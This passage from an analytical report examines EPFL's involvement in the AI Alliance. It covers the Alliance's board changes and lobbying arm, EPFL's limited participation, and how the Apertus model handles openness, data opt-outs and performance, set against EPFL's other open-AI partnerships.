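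The AI Alliance (2025) announcement gave ETH Zurich a seat on the Community's board and EPFL none. The other directors included Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl, which archives web pages, Jose Plehn of the data company BrightQuery, and Rebecca Weiss of MLCommons. Christopher Nguyen, who later became Project Tapestry's chief architect, and Sean Hughes of ServiceNow joined the Association's board. The boards changed considerably over the next year and a half:

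| Date | Community (charity) | Association (trade body) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Annunziata of IBM and an unnamed Meta representative (co-chairs), Lindahl, Plehn, Weiss, an unnamed ETH Zurich representative | Annunziata and an unnamed Meta representative (co-chairs), Hughes, Nguyen |
| April 2026 | Annunziata, Lindahl, Plehn, Weiss; Meta and ETH Zurich "to be announced" | Annunziata, Hughes, Nguyen; Meta "to be announced" |
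| June 2026 | Annunziata, Lindahl, Nguyen, Plehn, Weiss | Annunziata, Nguyen, Plehn |
| August 2026 | Annunziata (chairman), LeCun, Lindahl, Nguyen, Plehn, Weiss | Annunziata |
| 29 November 2026 | LeCun, Lindahl, Nguyen, Plehn, Weiss | No names listed |

In April 2026 the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still had no names for the Meta and ETH Zurich seats, and by June both seats were gone. By the end of November, Annunziata had left the list too, so neither founding company had a representative on the Community's board. No university had one either, unless one counts LeCun, who has a chair at New York University but is listed as the head of his own company. The ETH Zurich seat was on the charity's board, so it would not have given the school a vote on lobbying.

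The split answers part of the complaint about lobbying. Companies' dues now pay for the Association's policy work. The highest membership tier comes with a seat on its policy steering committee, and the second tier with a vote for the committee. Association members automatically belong to the Community, but the reverse is not true, so a university can join the Community's projects without paying for a campaign against a safety law. A university that does this also has no formal say in the campaign, which weakens the argument that public members balance the companies.

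In other ways the two bodies remain close. One team runs communications, marketing and finance for both, according to the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page of November 2026, and they share fundraising and recruitment targets. In June 2026 the AI Alliance still listed advocacy as one of the charity's own purposes. The Association advertises "200+ member organizations" beside a warning that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded". The Alliance gives the same figure for its whole membership. In its letter to New York, the Association wrote on behalf of an open-source community that included "academic experts, and nonprofits", but named none of them.

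The split therefore separates money and votes much better than it separates reputations. A legislator who receives a letter from the AI Alliance Association cannot easily tell that EPFL and CERN did not help write it. No critic in the English-language coverage appears to discuss EPFL's membership specifically, and the universities Field approached were all American. The general criticism still applies to EPFL to the extent that the Association gains influence from a name EPFL helped establish. The Alliance could fix most of this problem by listing the members that support each policy statement.

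## What EPFL has done in the Alliance since

There is little public sign that EPFL has helped decide what the Alliance does. The clearest trace of EPFL in the Alliance since the launch is a talk one professor gave in 2026. EPFL's largest contribution to open AI, the Apertus model, came out of a separate Swiss programme.

### The talk in Paris

Antoine Bosselut, an EPFL professor and one of the three leaders of Apertus, spoke in May 2026 at the Paris workshop for Project Tapestry, the Alliance's joint training project. He was the only person from EPFL among the 46 people the Alliance thanked for attending in Paris or online.

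According to the Alliance's summary of the talk, Bosselut argued that a coalition needs a reason to exist beyond producing another model. For Apertus, the reason was responsible use of data and coverage of many languages. Bosselut also advised the group to build data and evaluation pipelines that it could reuse for a second and third model. EPFL and its partners took a similar approach with Apertus 1.5, released two months later, which they built by training the first version further instead of starting again.

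The remaining lesson was to manage expectations, which the Apertus team had learned from user complaints. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported that some users were calling the model "unusable" weeks after its first release in September 2025. The project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, replied that Apertus was a foundation for others to adapt and not a finished rival to ChatGPT.

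The Alliance probably didn't take this advice. According to its workshop report, "there is no meaningful sovereignty without frontier performance", because people will not adopt a model that is much weaker than the best. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, who leads Apertus with Bosselut and EPFL's Martin Jaggi, takes nearly the opposite view. He said in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models" but about giving organisations something transparent to build on. The Swiss aim is easier to meet, since a canton that wants to translate sensitive documents on its own machines doesn't need the world's best model.

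A talk at the planning stage can influence a project, so this was real participation. But EPFL was not one of the four sites in Tapestry's first experiment that September, and there is no public sign that it has contributed staff, data or computing time to the project.

### Working groups, committees and a missing entry

The Alliance work of two of the universities that explained their reasons for joining in 2023 is better documented than EPFL's. Bob Shorten of Imperial College London now co-leads a climate group with an IBM researcher, according to the AI Alliance's *Climate and Sustainability Working Group* page. The Technical University of Munich is a partner in that group's GEO-Bench, a set of tests for models that analyse satellite data. EPFL is not a partner in either of the group's projects. The models on the AI Alliance's *Materials and Chemistry Working Group* page come from IBM.

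The AI Alliance's *Open Foundation Models and Datasets* page lists multilingual open models as one of its aims but mentions neither EPFL nor Apertus. This is the most surprising gap because this area is the closest to EPFL's own work.

EPFL may sit on the steering committee that guides the Alliance's projects, but no public source says that it does. When the Alliance split into two bodies in June 2025, it described the committee as representatives of 20 member organisations, including universities.

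The Alliance has also held an evening meetup at EPFL Innovation Park, the business park beside the campus, with talks on gaming AI benchmarks and on protein design. The Alliance's invitation listed two Alliance organisers as hosts and PyData Lausanne, a local programmers' group, as co-host. No EPFL laboratory or centre was a host, so the venue is weak evidence of EPFL's involvement.

The EPFL AI Center's partners page does not list the AI Alliance either. This omission is harder to dismiss, because the page covers more than the Center's own partnerships. It includes at least two that belong to the whole school, the EuroTech Universities Alliance and the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN). It also lists ELLIS and Adra, a European association for AI, data and robotics.

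Even so, EPFL is most likely still formally a member, and the Center has no joint work with the Alliance that it thinks worth listing. Neither side appears to have announced a departure, and the Alliance's charity is free to join, so EPFL does not have to decide each year whether to keep paying. But an inactive member would look much the same from outside as a former one, and Bosselut's talk does not settle the matter, since workshop speakers need not come from member organisations.

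### Apertus as a standard of openness

EPFL did not specify in its launch statement how open a model should be. Apertus is a practical answer, which EPFL did much to shape. The technical report, *Apertus*, lists a core team of 17, of whom 14 are affiliated with EPFL, including three who are also affiliated with ETH Zurich.

The first release came in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, using up to 4,096 graphics processors. The text covered 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English. In the ETH Board's *Switzerland and AI*, Jaggi said around 90% of the data behind Meta's Llama was in English.

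The team's treatment of people who do not want their work used is unusually thorough. Website owners can tell automated crawlers to stay away in a file called robots.txt. Most developers who respect such files at all check them only when they collect the text, so a site that blocks AI crawlers today may still be in a collection from 2015. The Apertus team applied the files backwards:

1. It ranked websites by how much text they contributed to two large public web collections, and took the top million in English and the top million in other languages.
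2. It fetched each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025.
3. Where the file blocked AI crawlers, the team removed the blocked content from all the crawls between 2013 and 2024.

The method removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest. It has gaps. The team treated text as usable if it could not find a robots.txt file, and the method does not protect authors whose work someone else has copied to another site.

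The team also left out about 2% of the tokens when scoring the model's predictions during training, to keep it from memorizing long passages and reciting them. In tests, the model did not reproduce passages verbatim, even those that had appeared 128 times in training.

Requests that arrive after a release are harder to honour. On the download page for the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the developers promise to update their filters, publish new weights at least twice a year, and advise users to switch to them. The developers cannot make anyone switch, so open weights create the same difficulty for privacy as for misuse.

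A comparison with Llama 2, Meta's main open-weight model when the Alliance began, shows how far apart two "open" models can be.

| | Llama 2 (2023) | Apertus (first release, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Final versions | Final versions and snapshots from during training |
| Training data | Withheld | Openly available sources, with scripts to rebuild the filtered collection |
| Code | Code to run and adapt the model, but not to train it from scratch | Code for preparing the data, training and testing |
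| Licence | Meta's own, with special terms for the largest companies | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence |

The training data is the most important difference between the two releases. A newspaper can check whether its articles were used to train Apertus, but with Llama 2 it can only guess or go to court. The snapshots and training code let researchers find out when in training a behaviour appeared and test whether different data would have prevented it. Groups such as EleutherAI and BigScience had already published large models with their data before Llama 2 came out, so its age does not excuse not publishing its data.

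The licensing contrast between Apertus and Llama has become less sharp. Anyone who downloads Apertus 1.5 from its main page must accept an acceptable use policy as well as Apache 2.0, and must share an email address with the developers. Meta also attached a use policy to Llama 2. Strict open-source advocates, who believe a licence must allow any use, could object to both. Apertus still has nothing like Meta's special terms for the largest companies.

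### What the openness costs

According to the technical report, the first Apertus outperformed other fully open models of its size and some open-weight ones on multilingual tests. But Ibrahim found that on other benchmarks the team published, the 70-billion-parameter model was well behind open-weight models of similar size, particularly in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, an AI company in the canton of Ticino, estimated that the model was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

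Version 1.5 of Apertus, from July 2026, can also process images and sound, reason before it answers, and take in four times as much text at once. Artificialy often prefers Apertus to other models for translation between Switzerland's national languages, but still rates it below other open-weight models at tasks that involve several independent steps. Ticino's government is adopting Apertus for administrative documents. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, found that the new version followed instructions better but too often gave answers that its sources did not support. Liip had not used Apertus for any client by September 2026.

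Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has built on Apertus, attributes part of the gap to data that a fully open developer cannot use. This is plausible, but the text excluded because of robots.txt files was a small share of the total, so its absence is unlikely to explain the whole gap unless that text was exceptionally good. Companies also have licensed and undisclosed data, and usually far more computing power.

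EPFL has not always insisted on full openness in its own research. On 30 November 2023, five days before the Alliance's launch, it presented Meditron, a pair of medical language models, in *A large language model for medical knowledge* (2023). The researchers built Meditron by training Meta's Llama 2 further on selected medical text. They could not have done this with a closed model such as GPT-4, and training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch would have cost far more. EPFL therefore had a practical interest in Meta's releases when it joined the Alliance, even though nobody outside Meta could examine Llama 2's training data.

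The same line of work has since moved towards the stricter standard. In 2026 EPFL released MeditronFO, a framework for building medical models on fully open ones, which include Apertus but not Llama 2. EPFL said it did so because hidden training data and design choices make independent review of medical AI virtually impossible.

### Where the computing power and partnerships went

EPFL's resources for open AI have gone mainly into the Swiss AI Initiative, its joint programme with ETH Zurich. Besides the computing time it started with, the initiative has CHF 20 million from the ETH Board for 2025 to 2028. It allocated another 8.5 million processor-hours in its third round of large projects alone. Since 2024 the two schools have run it through the Swiss National AI Institute, which they lead jointly.

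The two schools have equal votes on the steering committee that sets the Swiss AI Initiative's strategy and allocates its resources, according to the initiative's *Organization* page. EPFL's three voting members are Bosselut, Jaggi and Pascal Frossard, who co-signed the school's statement on joining the Alliance. Nobody from EPFL has appeared on any board list that the Alliance has published.

The institute's industry members also differ from the Alliance's. Google was among the companies whose absence from the Alliance reporters noted in 2023, but it is a member of the institute. IBM and Meta are not among the industry partners that EPFL lists. EPFL has not sided with the Alliance's founders against companies with closed models.

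In January 2026 EPFL signed a memorandum of understanding with Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. According to Stanford HAI (2026), the two will explore sharing computing power and working together on benchmarks and on models with open code and data. Stéphanie Lacour, an EPFL vice-president, hoped the agreement would help shape AI "beyond commercial interests". Much of this repeats the Alliance's 2023 objectives, but with universities in charge. The memorandum is only a framework, and the announcement named no specific model or budget.

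EPFL has found other partners for safety testing. In 2026, Jaggi's laboratory and the United Nations' computing centre published a framework for evaluating language models. EPFL (2026) credited ICAIN with bringing them together, a role one might expect the Alliance to play.

The Swiss AI Initiative is also gathering a loose coalition of its own. At its second summit for builders of open language models, held in Lausanne, participants discussed pooling computing power, sharing evaluation methods and forming what some called a "NATO of AI". Some also raised the possibility of coordinated advocacy to keep open research legally viable, according to EPFL's *Open-Source LLM Builders Summit*. Bosselut sat on the summit's scientific committee. The organisers want to hold the summit twice a year, and the next one took place on 30 September 2026.

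None of this appears to have depended on the Alliance. The two schools announced the Swiss AI Initiative before the Alliance existed, and Swiss public bodies provided its money and computing power. The announcements of the national institute and the Stanford agreement do not mention the Alliance. Apertus did draw on the work of other Alliance members, since much of its training text comes from collections that Hugging Face built from Common Crawl's web archive. But anyone can download those collections, so EPFL did not need to be a member to use them.

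Current AI, a public-interest partnership founded in Paris in 2025, is the most likely exception. It chose Apertus to run its experimental chatbot, and its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, spoke on the same day as Bosselut at the Tapestry workshop. The Alliance may have strengthened that connection, though the two could easily have met elsewhere. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* attributes the choice to Current AI's independent evaluation of the available models.
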